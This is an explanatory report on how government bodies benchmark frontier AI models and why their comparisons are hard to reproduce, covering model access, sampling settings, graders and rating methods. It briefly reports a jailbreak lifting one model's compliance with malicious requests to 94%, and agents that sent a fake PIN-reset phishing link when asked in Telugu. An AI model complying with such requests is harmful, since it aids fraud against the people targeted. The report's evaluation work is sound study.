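# Government comparisons of frontier AI models and why they are hard to reproduce

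## Who compares the models, and what a score depends on

Several governments test frontier AI models, the most capable current general-purpose models, and publish or share comparisons of them. Most of the tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Officials use the results to judge how people might misuse a model, how one country's models compare with another's, and which systems an agency should buy.

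These comparisons are hard to check because most of the models run on computers that the vendor controls. Evaluators reach them through an API, an interface that carries prompts in and answers out, and the vendor can change the system behind it. A second test of nominally the same model on nominally the same benchmark may then give a different score (a re-run discrepancy). Evaluators can't tell whether a changed model, a changed setting or chance caused the discrepancy unless they have a provenance record, which is the information that ties each score to the exact model, settings, code, date and logs of its run.

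### The public bodies

The American body is on its third name. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In June 2025, by NIST's account, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and most of its published evaluations carry that name. By late October 2026 it had become CAISSI, a change that FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) described as recent. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, an undated web page, spells out both the acronym and the mandate. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence.)

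Under that mandate the centre signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses American and "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and it represents US interests against foreign regulation of American technology. The centre may well measure honestly, but this mandate gives outsiders more reason than usual to ask how it got its numbers.

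The centre publishes assessments of particular models, such as the Chinese DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and guidance on how to test. An Associated Press story, carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research, had no permanent leader and had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. The halt was either partial or short, since the centre released a draft for comment on 24 November, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives a person beyond what that person already knows. In July, Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported that NIST also runs a separate programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that only NIST supplies.

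The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has a budget roughly eight times the American centre's $10 million a year, according to Associated Press figures. It tests leading models before and after their release. Its first public overview, the Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, draws on two years of such tests. The institute also shares findings with the AI companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts, according to its *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), so the public presumably sees only part of what it measures.

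The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, was one of three bodies that ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise on AI agents. The Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents the results and warns that small changes in evaluation design can significantly affect them. Singapore's AI Safety Institute took part in a series of posts on evaluation practice and hosts joint guidance on its website.

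All of these belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It dates from November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates it in 2026 (AI Security Institute, *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). The Network publishes results of joint tests and, since July 2026, common guidance for outside evaluators (the Network, *Best Practice*, 2026).

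### From a question to a recorded score

To test a model on a multiple-choice question in graduate-level chemistry, the evaluator's program turns the question into a prompt. It wraps the question in a template ("answer with a single letter", say) and may add a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's input. Some tasks, such as breaking into a practice computer, need more than one reply. For these, the evaluator adds a scaffold, a program that gives the model tools, runs it in a loop and limits its budget. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings until the results reflect what the model can do.

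The program then sends a request that names a model. The name may refer to a snapshot, which is a dated and supposedly fixed version, or be an alias, which the vendor can point to a new version at any time. Version drift is a change in the system behind an unchanged name. The change may be in the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or in the software around them.

The evaluator sends settings along with each request. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. The sampling settings control how the next token is drawn from these probabilities. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The top_k setting restricts the draw to the k most likely tokens, while top_p restricts it to the smallest group of likely tokens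 whose probabilities add up to p. On many recent models, the evaluator can also choose a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, and a token budget, which caps the length of its output. A model that runs out of budget halfway through its reasoning gets no mark, even if it was on the right track.

The evaluator cannot see the next steps. The vendor may add its own system prompt. System-level safeguards, meaning filters and classifiers around the model, can block the question or alter the answer. These safeguards are separate from refusals trained into the model, but both can show up as wrong answers in a table of scores.

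A score also depends on the serving configuration: the hardware, numerical precision, inference software, prompt template and context length (how much text the model can take in at once). Vendors often save money by storing weights at lower precision, called quantisation, which can reduce quality. The Network warns that different providers may serve the same underlying model with "materially different capabilities". It adds that outputs vary even at temperature zero, partly because of how a provider batches requests from different customers.

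A grader then marks the model's answer. If the answer is a single letter, a few lines of code can mark it. For a written answer, the grader is often a second language model with a marking scheme and its own version and prompt. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), points out that such a grader can make systematic mistakes, for example in counting refusals, and so skew results in one direction.

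Finally, the score depends on how the evaluator combines repeated attempts. Suppose a model gets this chemistry question right on 60% of tries. It scores 60% if the evaluator averages its attempts, about 65% if at least two out of three must be right, and about 94% if one out of three is enough. All three metrics are legitimate, and an evaluator could report any of them as "accuracy" without stating the rule.

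### Repeatable, reproducible, comparable

Evaluators want three things from a score. Repeatability means that the same team gets the same result again with the same setup, within the range of chance. Reproducibility means that another team gets it by following the same method. Comparability means that two models were tested on fair terms, so a difference between their scores reflects a difference between the models. On the first two, the Network's published consensus is that evaluations should be "in principle, repeatable", and UK AISI's summary adds that reports should let others replicate the results.

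Fair terms for a comparison are harder to define. According to the Network, the same grader should always mark every model against the same criteria, but the choice of prompts and settings depends on what the evaluator wants to know. An evaluator studying how models respond to a particular prompt should give every model that prompt. An evaluator who wants to know what each model is capable of should use the prompt and settings that suit it, because a prompt that works badly on a model reveals little about its ability. Both approaches are defensible, and they can rank two models differently.

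A score can be perfectly repeatable and still be unfit for comparing models. DualChem, a benchmark that the company Scale AI built in partnership with the US centre, has 600 chemistry questions, and FedScoop reports that the best models answer roughly 67% correctly. If one vendor's filter blocked 60 questions on a test of that size, another vendor's blocked none, and blocked answers counted as wrong, the first model could lose up to ten percentage points. Later runs would show the same loss, even if a different team ran them through the same API. The comparison would be misleading as a ranking of chemical knowledge, but it might be accurate as a ranking of what an ordinary customer can get from the two products.

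A fair comparison can also be impossible to reproduce. Evaluators might test two models in the same week, with carefully chosen settings for each, but if both vendors retire those versions a month later, nobody can repeat the test.

### What a measured gap contains

The difference between two models' scores has three parts:

**measured gap = true gap + (setup effect on model A − setup effect on model B) + sampling noise**

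The true gap is the average difference the two models would show across all questions of this kind, under the conditions the comparison claims to describe. The evaluator chooses those conditions and has to state them. A setup effect is the number of points a model gains or loses because the actual test departed from those conditions, through a filter, a quantised copy, a short token budget or a biased grader. Sampling noise is the chance variation in scores that comes from which questions the benchmark includes and which tokens are sampled from the model.

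Setup effects don't change the gap between two models' scores if they affect both equally, as when a poorly designed template lowers each score by three points. But identical settings don't guarantee equal effects, because the same template can suit one model and lower the other's score.

ISED illustrates the noise in a single score with a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 74% to 89%. A second model with 87 correct answers looks better, but the intervals overlap and the lead may be due to chance. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the four-point gap has a margin of error of about ten points either way. That margin falls to about four points with 600 questions and about one point with 10,000.

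Now suppose that the rival ran at a higher reasoning effort and that this alone added three points to its score. With 100 questions, noise would hide the difference. With 10,000, the evaluator would report a lead of four points, give or take one, when the true lead was one point. The extra questions shrink only the last term, the noise, so the reported lead is still wrong but looks more trustworthy because its interval is narrower.

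Repeated attempts at each question have the same limit. They average out the randomness of token sampling but don't reduce the error from the choice of questions or from the setup. Better statistics also help only with noise. NIST's report AI 800-3 fits a statistical model to the results of 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. According to its abstract, this quantifies uncertainty more efficiently than existing regression-free methods, and also estimates how hard each question is and where the variance comes from. That helps in deciding whether a four-point lead is luck. But if every run of a model went through the same filter, the data can't show what the model would have scored without it. Finding that out requires information about the setup or a test under a second setup.

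### Three ways to reach a model

How much of the setup an evaluator can see or control depends mostly on how it gets access to the model. It can use the public API on the same terms as any customer. It can also negotiate an agreement with the vendor to test a model before release or with its safeguards lowered. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer publishes the weights, the evaluator can download them and run the model itself.

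| | Public API | Access by agreement | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The vendor decides what answers to a name | Can be an unreleased version, which may differ from the one that ships | The evaluator keeps the file |
| Vendor's system prompt | Possible, and often invisible | Depends on what the vendor discloses | None, unless the evaluator adds one |
| System-level safeguards | Those that customers face | The vendor can lower or remove them | None, unless the evaluator adds them |
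| Serving configuration | The vendor's | Usually the vendor's | The evaluator's |
| Sampling settings | Those the vendor exposes | Those the vendor exposes or agrees to add | All of them |
| Scaffold and grader | The evaluator's | The evaluator's | The evaluator's |

Using downloaded weights is clearly the best route for repeatability, since nobody can alter the file from outside. It is less clearly the best for comparability, because the evaluator has to serve the model correctly and may choose a configuration that few real users have. The Network singles out self-hosting as a particular risk for what it calls degraded serving, where a poor choice of quantisation, a bug in the inference software or a misconfigured template can lower a model's scores without any visible error.

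The problem is worst when a comparison mixes access routes, as when an evaluator runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and uses an American model through the vendor's API. The evaluator might accidentally lower the first model's score by setting it up badly, while the vendor has tuned the second and may have put a filter in front of it. These effects need not cancel out, and the evaluator can directly investigate only its own setup.

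The Network recommends running a small set of questions, checking whether the results broadly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and investigating any large discrepancy. This should catch a badly broken installation, but it will probably miss a loss of two or three points, which is enough to reorder closely matched models. The check also relies on the developer's figures, which come from a setup the developer chose, so a mismatch may mean that the evaluator's copy is faulty or only that the developer tested under more favorable conditions.

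## What the institutes' published comparisons disclose

Most published government comparisons are between Chinese open-weight models and American closed ones. The evaluators therefore access the two groups of models differently, and readers need to know how the evaluators ran each model to judge a reported gap.

### The main results

CAISI's series began in September 2025 with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. In cyber and software engineering, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1, DeepSeek's strongest model of the three. The gaps were wider in security, where R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak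 (a prompt designed to get around refusals), compared with 8% for the American models.

In December, CAISI (2025) judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking to be the most capable Chinese model at its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. The improvement varied by benchmark. The two models tied at 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, but K2 Thinking led by 50.5% to 36.7% on CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on known software flaws.

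On 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged the frontier by about eight months. These are its scores, in per cent, with an overall rating in the last row:

| Benchmark | Public tasks? | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 (imputed) | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 74 | 73 |
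| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | No | 78 | 60 | 44 | 41 |
| FrontierScience | Yes | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 90 | 87 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Semi-private | 79 | 63 | 46 | no score |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 97 | 90 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Yes | 96 | 95 | 96 | 93 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 99 | 94 | 96 | 92 |
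| Overall rating | | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 |

CAISI's July report, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when the Chinese company Z.ai released it on 16 June. It rated the model level with GPT-5.2 (December 2025) overall and with Opus 4.6 (February 2026) in cyber capabilities.

The British and American institutes then jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's latest model at the time, and reported the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5.

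Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, and CAISI published an assessment of its cyber capabilities on 17 September. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, quote CAISI's finding that the model was "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its assessment on 30 October. According to the headline of 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), the model's ability to write attack code is more than twice its predecessor's. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, makes the same "more than doubles" claim for exploitation benchmarks.

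UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* pools results from more than 30 systems to show trends, and the institute states that it does not mean to compare specific models or developers. It found, for instance, that the best models completed hour-long software tasks over 40% of the time by mid-2025, up from under 5% in late 2023. The institute did name models in a July 2026 post, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the closed frontier.

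### What the institutes state about their runs

The next table covers the documents in which the institutes describe their own tests. A dash means the account of methods omits that detail. NIST's September 2025 summary omits the setup, which the full DeepSeek report describes, and CAISI's page on Kimi K2 Thinking refers readers to the same report, so they share a column.

| | DeepSeek 2025 (summary) and Kimi K2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | UK trends report | UK open-weight post |
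|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Names only | Names only | Names, plus the FP8 variant | Names only | Withheld | Names only |
| Access route | See full report | Own servers for V4 Pro; – for US models | Stated for both sides | – | API access to checkpoints | Open models: not the developers' own services |
| Precision | See full report | – | FP8 for GLM-5.2 | – | – | – |
| Sampling settings | See full report | "Developer-recommended" for V4 Pro | "Developer-recommended" for GLM-5.2 | – | – | – |
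| Reasoning effort | See full report | All models | GLM-5.2 only | – | – | – |
| Scaffold | See full report | Named | Named | – | For one benchmark | – |
| Budget | See full report | Stated | Stated | For the network attack | – | Stated |
| Number of attempts | See full report | – | – | 10 on the network attack | Usually 10 per task | 5 per task, 10 per network attack |
| Logs released | – | – | – | – | – | – |

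CAISI's disclosure improved between May and July 2026. Its GLM-5.2 report is the most detailed of these documents, and a competent outside team could reproduce most of its tests of Chinese models. The report gives much less detail about the American models. "GPT-5.5" is a product name, and CAISI does not publish which snapshot it tested or when it ran the tests.

The dates matter because CAISI seems to reuse old results. Its May and July reports share eight benchmarks, and GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each have the same rounded scores in both reports on all eight. Fresh runs would almost certainly have changed at least one score by a point. Reuse is reasonable and saves money, but it means that CAISI may have tested GLM-5.2 months after the models in the neighbouring columns. In July CAISI disclosed that it had tested the American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. The May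 report doesn't mention this, but if CAISI reused the scores, it presumably applies to the May figures too.

Readers can sometimes work out a missing setting from the published scores. CAISI doesn't give the number of attempts per question on OTIS-AIME, which has 30 questions, but the five scores in the July report are 98.6, 99.5, 97.1, 100 and 97.1%. If every question got the same number of attempts, seven is the smallest number that can produce all of those percentages. This method fails on larger benchmarks.

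The phrase "developer-recommended settings" indicates that CAISI did not invent values for temperature or top_p that would handicap a model, but it doesn't give the values used. Those are on the developer's pages, which the developer can edit.

CAISI is more precise about its agents. It used the standard ReAct agent from Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation software. A ReAct agent works in a loop: the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and reasons again. CAISI gave each run a budget of weighted tokens, counting output at 100%, unique input at 23% and total input at 2%. If an agent writes 200,000 tokens, takes in 600,000 unique ones and rereads its growing history until total input reaches 10 million, it has used 200,000 + 138,000 + 200,000 = 538,000 weighted tokens. That exceeds the 500,000 limit for SWE-Bench Verified but not the 1 million limit for PortBench. A model that checks its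 work at length will reach such a limit sooner than a terse one, so scores depend partly on the budget. CAISI notes that its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' and attributes this to its system prompt, scaffold and token budget.

UK AISI discloses more about repetition but less about nearly everything else. In the trends report, it doesn't name the models because its aim is to show trends, and it withholds its methods for high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. It says developers sometimes give it checkpoints before release, or with different safeguards from the public version. Some of its older data points come from later checkpoints but are plotted at the original model's release date. If those checkpoints were better than the originals, early models look stronger than they were and progress looks slower. UK AISI acknowledges this but doesn't give the names or dates readers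 would need to correct for it.

### Two routes to the models

In its evaluation of GLM-5.2, CAISI queried OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud-based APIs. It downloaded the weights for Z.ai's and DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on cloud servers it rented. It did not use Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API or any third-party host, and it warns that tests through those services may give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

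Testing downloaded copies of the Chinese models makes sense because the files can't change between runs and CAISI presumably doesn't want to send its private test questions to a company in Beijing. In the capability tests, the American models' filters were switched off, so neither side had system-level safeguards, and the different means of access distort those results less than they might have. In the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them, with filters, and the Chinese models as someone would run them at home. That compares two realistic situations, but it doesn't isolate how well each developer trained its model to refuse.

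When CAISI hosts a model itself, it can make its own mistakes. It had to choose a numerical precision for GLM-5.2, and it chose FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, over the unquantised FP16 version, which uses 16. It did so because Z.ai "seems" to serve FP8 to its own users, which CAISI inferred from a listing on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. FP8 is a sensible choice for measuring what customers get, but it may slightly understate what the best version of the weights can do.

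CAISI then checked the installation by reproducing Z.ai's reported scores on GPQA-Diamond and AIME 2026, a mathematics contest. For DeepSeek V4 Pro it checked only GPQA-Diamond. The Network recommends this kind of check, but noise limits what it can catch. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond with a standard error of 2.0 points, so a three-point loss would fall within the 95% interval of about four points either way. CAISI doesn't say how close a match it required.

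A bigger weakness is that exam questions are short, whereas agents run for a long time. Suppose a fault in the inference software spoils one step in every 200. On questions that take a single step, the model's score drops by half a percentage point, too little to notice. On a task with 100 steps and no chance of recovery, the probability that no step is spoiled is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 61%. Real agents recover from many errors, so the true loss would be smaller, but still far larger than on GPQA. Faults in how the software parses tool calls or handles very long inputs might not show up on GPQA at all.

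In CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro has large deficits on PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive-Diamond. DeepSeek's own report did not include these benchmarks, so CAISI had no developer scores to reproduce on them. A serving fault is probably not the main explanation for the deficits, because UK AISI ran different cyber tasks and also found V4 Pro months behind the frontier. The two institutes even matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model, Opus 4.6.

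### From scores to a rating

To get from a table of scores to "eight months behind", CAISI first reduces each model to a single number. It uses an approach based on item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing for estimating students' ability and questions' difficulty from the same set of answers. In CAISI's version the models are the students and the benchmark tasks are the questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

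**p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)**

A model whose capability θ equals the task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). For two models attempting the same task, the ratio of their odds is e^(θ_A − θ_B), because the difficulty cancels out. The formula therefore assumes that one model's advantage over another, in odds, is the same on every task. CAISI fits all the θs and δs together, giving equal weight to each of its five domains and to each benchmark within a domain. It reports θ on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point advantage multiplies the odds of success by ten.

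GPT-5.5 has a rating of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of success on a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of V4 Pro. The difference in their success rates depends heavily on the task. If V4 Pro succeeds 10%, 50% or 90% of the time, the formula predicts that GPT-5.5 will succeed 61%, 93% or 99% of the time, respectively.

The actual scores on some benchmarks imply odds ratios much smaller than fourteen. The ratio is about 4.5 on PortBench (78% against 44%) and 1.3 on FrontierScience (79% against 74%). Averaging across tasks explains part of the gap. If V4 Pro solved half of a benchmark's tasks 10% of the time and the other half 90% of the time, it would average 50%. With fourteenfold odds on every task, GPT-5.5 would average about 80%, which is only a fourfold advantage in the overall odds. The rest of the gap is probably due to poor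 statistical fit, since a single number can't describe a model that nearly matches the frontier in contest mathematics but is far behind at rewriting programs. CAISI chose this variant of IRT for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance". It has not explained how it fits PortBench, which gives partial marks, into a model that treats answers as either right or wrong.

Ratings also change when CAISI refits its statistical model. The scale has no natural zero, since adding 100 points to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. New AI models can also shift the estimated difficulties. If no AI model has solved a task, CAISI can tell only that it is hard, and the first success lets it estimate the difficulty more accurately.

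Changing the benchmarks can alter even the gap between two models, although the models' answers stay the same. Suppose model A scores 80% on two benchmarks, while model B scores 80% on one and 40% on the other, and all tasks within a benchmark are equally difficult. Fitting only the benchmark where they tie gives a gap of zero, fitting only the other gives 311 points, and fitting both with equal weight gives about 180.

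CAISI used 16 benchmarks in the fit for its May report and 15 in the fit for its overall ratings in July, with 35 models in each. The July table omits ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract-reasoning test in the May table, and adds a cyber test called ExploitBench. CAISI doesn't publish task-by-task results, so outsiders can't determine how much of any change in rating comes from the change in benchmarks.

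V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond deserves extra caution because it is an imputed score. CAISI ran only some of the 285 tasks and used item response theory (IRT) to estimate the result for the whole set. The usual method predicts the missing answers from the model's estimated capability and each task's difficulty, which assumes that the IRT formula holds for the untested tasks. CAISI doesn't state how many tasks it ran. The July report repeats the 32% without an error margin, although the other models' scores on that test have margins of almost three points.

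Kimi K3's cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks all involve flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. UK AISI and CAISI attribute the short list of tests to the "specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They published on 23 July, before the planned release of the weights, so they can't have downloaded the public files as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. They give K3 a wider confidence interval than the other models, but that interval can't show whether exploit development is a fair proxy for general cyber skill. CAISI's scores for two American models suggest that it may not be. Anthropic's Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57% to 41% on ExploitBench but lost to it by 71% to 66% on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

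### The dispute over the eight-month lag

CAISI expresses V4 Pro's rating as a lag by comparing it with the ratings of earlier American models. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. CAISI reads DeepSeek's own figures as showing V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

Sampling noise can't explain a difference of that size. If GPT-5 scored around 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260 about eight months later, the American frontier was rising by roughly 57 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's margin of ±28 points equals about half a month of progress. The choice of benchmarks can matter much more. A shift of 180 points, as in the example with models A and B, would equal about three months.

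The disagreement is mostly about which benchmarks count. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of CAISI's nine (FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests) and trailed by one point on GPQA-Diamond and five on SWE-Bench Verified. Its large deficits were 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, 16 on PortBench and 17 on ARC-AGI-2. Outsiders can't obtain the PortBench tasks, ARC-AGI-2's are semi-private, and the CTF-Archive-Diamond score is the imputed one. The eight-month figure therefore depends most on the results that are hardest to check. If ARC-AGI-2 was also the only abstract-reasoning benchmark in the fit, it alone carried a fifth of the weight.

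That is a real objection to private benchmarks, particularly when the agency that builds them has a mandate to assess "adversary" AI. But the questions in public benchmarks can end up in a model's training data, and developers can tune their models to them. UK AISI saw signs of this in its trends report, which put the lag of open models at four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combination of mainstream benchmarks, and at up to eight months on long tasks from the evaluation group METR. The institute suggested that developers trailing the frontier might be optimising harder for mainstream benchmarks, or that open models might struggle more with long agentic work.

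CAISI's scores fit both explanations. V4 Pro was well behind on both ARC-AGI-2, which isn't agentic, and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is agentic but public.

CAISI responds to the suspicion of cherry-picking by stating that it "pre-committed to its overall benchmark suite" and did not choose benchmarks by their results. If so, it could not have dropped tests on which V4 Pro did well, and the table does include the four on which V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6. The claim would be more convincing if the report cited a dated public record of the commitment. Pre-commitment also doesn't show that the suite was a good one or that its five domains should be weighted equally. Nor does the commitment cover the chart comparing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks with CAISI's, because the caption says CAISI's half shows benchmarks "on which DeepSeek V4 lags".

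Other estimates help show how much the lag depends on the tests. CAISI's lags for GLM-5.2 follow from the release dates of the American models it found comparable. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives an estimate for GLM-5.3.

| Source | Model and tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's figures, as read by CAISI | V4 Pro, benchmarks chosen by DeepSeek | About 2 months |
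| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | V4 Pro, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, Epoch's cyber index | 6–7 months |

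These rows cover different models and skills, so they shouldn't be averaged. None of the outside estimates supports a lag as short as two months, though most of them cover only cyber. UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort at elicitation. But its range of four to seven months may understate V4 Pro's lag. On the simulated network attack, V4 Pro scored below Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't itself at the cyber frontier. "Several months behind, and further behind on long or unfamiliar tasks" seems well supported, while "eight months" is one reasonable summary of the results from a single suite.

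Cost comparisons are even more sensitive to the evaluator's choices. In 2025 CAISI found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model at a similar level of performance, and TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* identifies the American model as GPT-5-mini. For V4 Pro, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost across the seven ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher.

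UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Opus 4.5, the model it matched on narrow cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. CAISI's rule suits a buyer looking for the cheapest adequate American substitute, but it excludes expensive American models by design, so it could not have produced a ratio like UK AISI's.

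## Experiments on sampling settings and repeated runs

Most published government comparisons leave out the sampling settings, the number of attempts or both. The institutes have run some experiments on how much these choices matter, mostly in their international network's joint testing exercises.

### Three joint exercises

The Network held its first two exercises in November 2024 and February 2025. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, they showed that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes". The second exercise, which tested conversations in several languages, also led the institutes to change how they mark answers. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the full report on the third exercise, explains that in that exercise the institutes used two language models as judges instead of one, and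 left the judges' verdicts off the human annotators' sheets to avoid influencing them.

The third exercise had nine participants and two strands. Its aim was to learn how to test agents rather than to rank them, so the report identifies the models only as A to F.

Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of private data, in which an agent passed a task by behaving safely. Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average across nine languages, and Model B, a smaller open one, passed 23%. Each language had 156 tasks, and each model attempted them once. At a pass rate of 46%, the 95% margin of error for each language is about eight points either way, so many of the differences between languages could be chance. Some were probably real, though. For example, both agents refused in English to pose as a phone company's employee and send a customer a fake PIN-reset link, but did it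 when the request was in Telugu.

The choice of grader mattered at least as much. Human annotators set the official pass rates. Depending on the language, one judge model disagreed with them on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%, usually because the judge was too lenient. A judge that wrongly passed 20% of tasks would raise the pass rate by 20 points, far more than the sampling error.

South Korea's institute also tested Model A at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, with five runs at each, and found no significant differences. The result is reassuring but covers only one model's safety behaviour, and the same judge models marked the responses, so their mistakes could have hidden a small effect.

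### One temperature for two models

The British-led strand tested hacking skill. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on Cybench (40 professional-level exercises) and Intercode (79 tasks that proved much easier). In each task, the agent solves a security puzzle to find a hidden string. The baseline settings were a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and access to Python and a bash command line. The institutes then varied the settings one at a time.

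| Setting | Values | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.7, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 | E did worse at high temperatures, F did not |
| Token limit | 2.5 million, 5 million | Almost no extra successes |
| Attempts per task | Up to 10 | Uncertainty levelled off after about five |
| Agent prompt | Baseline and two that ask for more reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | All, no Python tool, no bash tools | No significant effect |

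The "no significant effect" entries come from HiBayES, UK AISI's framework for hierarchical statistical models. It estimates how each setting shifts the odds of success while allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks and between benchmarks. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only on Model E. Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39% as temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, although the number of distinct commands it tried more than doubled.

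The list of key findings at the end of the report reverses the two models, with F's accuracy falling as temperature rose and E's hardly changing. UK AISI repeats this on its summary page. It is almost certainly a labelling mistake, since the HiBayES estimates, the success rates by temperature and the command counts all point to E. But people who read only the summary will think F's accuracy declined.

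Temperature works by rescaling the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens. If token i has score zᵢ, the probability of drawing it at temperature T is

**pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)**

Suppose one good token competes with 10,000 bad ones, each with a raw score 14 lower than the good one's. At a temperature of 0.7, the chance of drawing any bad token is about 0.002%. At 1.15 it is about 5%, which would be enough to derail an agent that writes thousands of tokens. A top_k of 64 would keep at most 63 of the bad tokens and cut their combined chance at 1.15 to about 0.03%.

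Model F ran with a top_k of 64 and a top_p of 0.95. Model E had no top_k limit and a top_p of 1, which excludes no tokens. Seah and colleagues think this difference explains why only E had problems. That is plausible, but the institutes did not test it by running E with F's limits, and the models may differ in other relevant ways.

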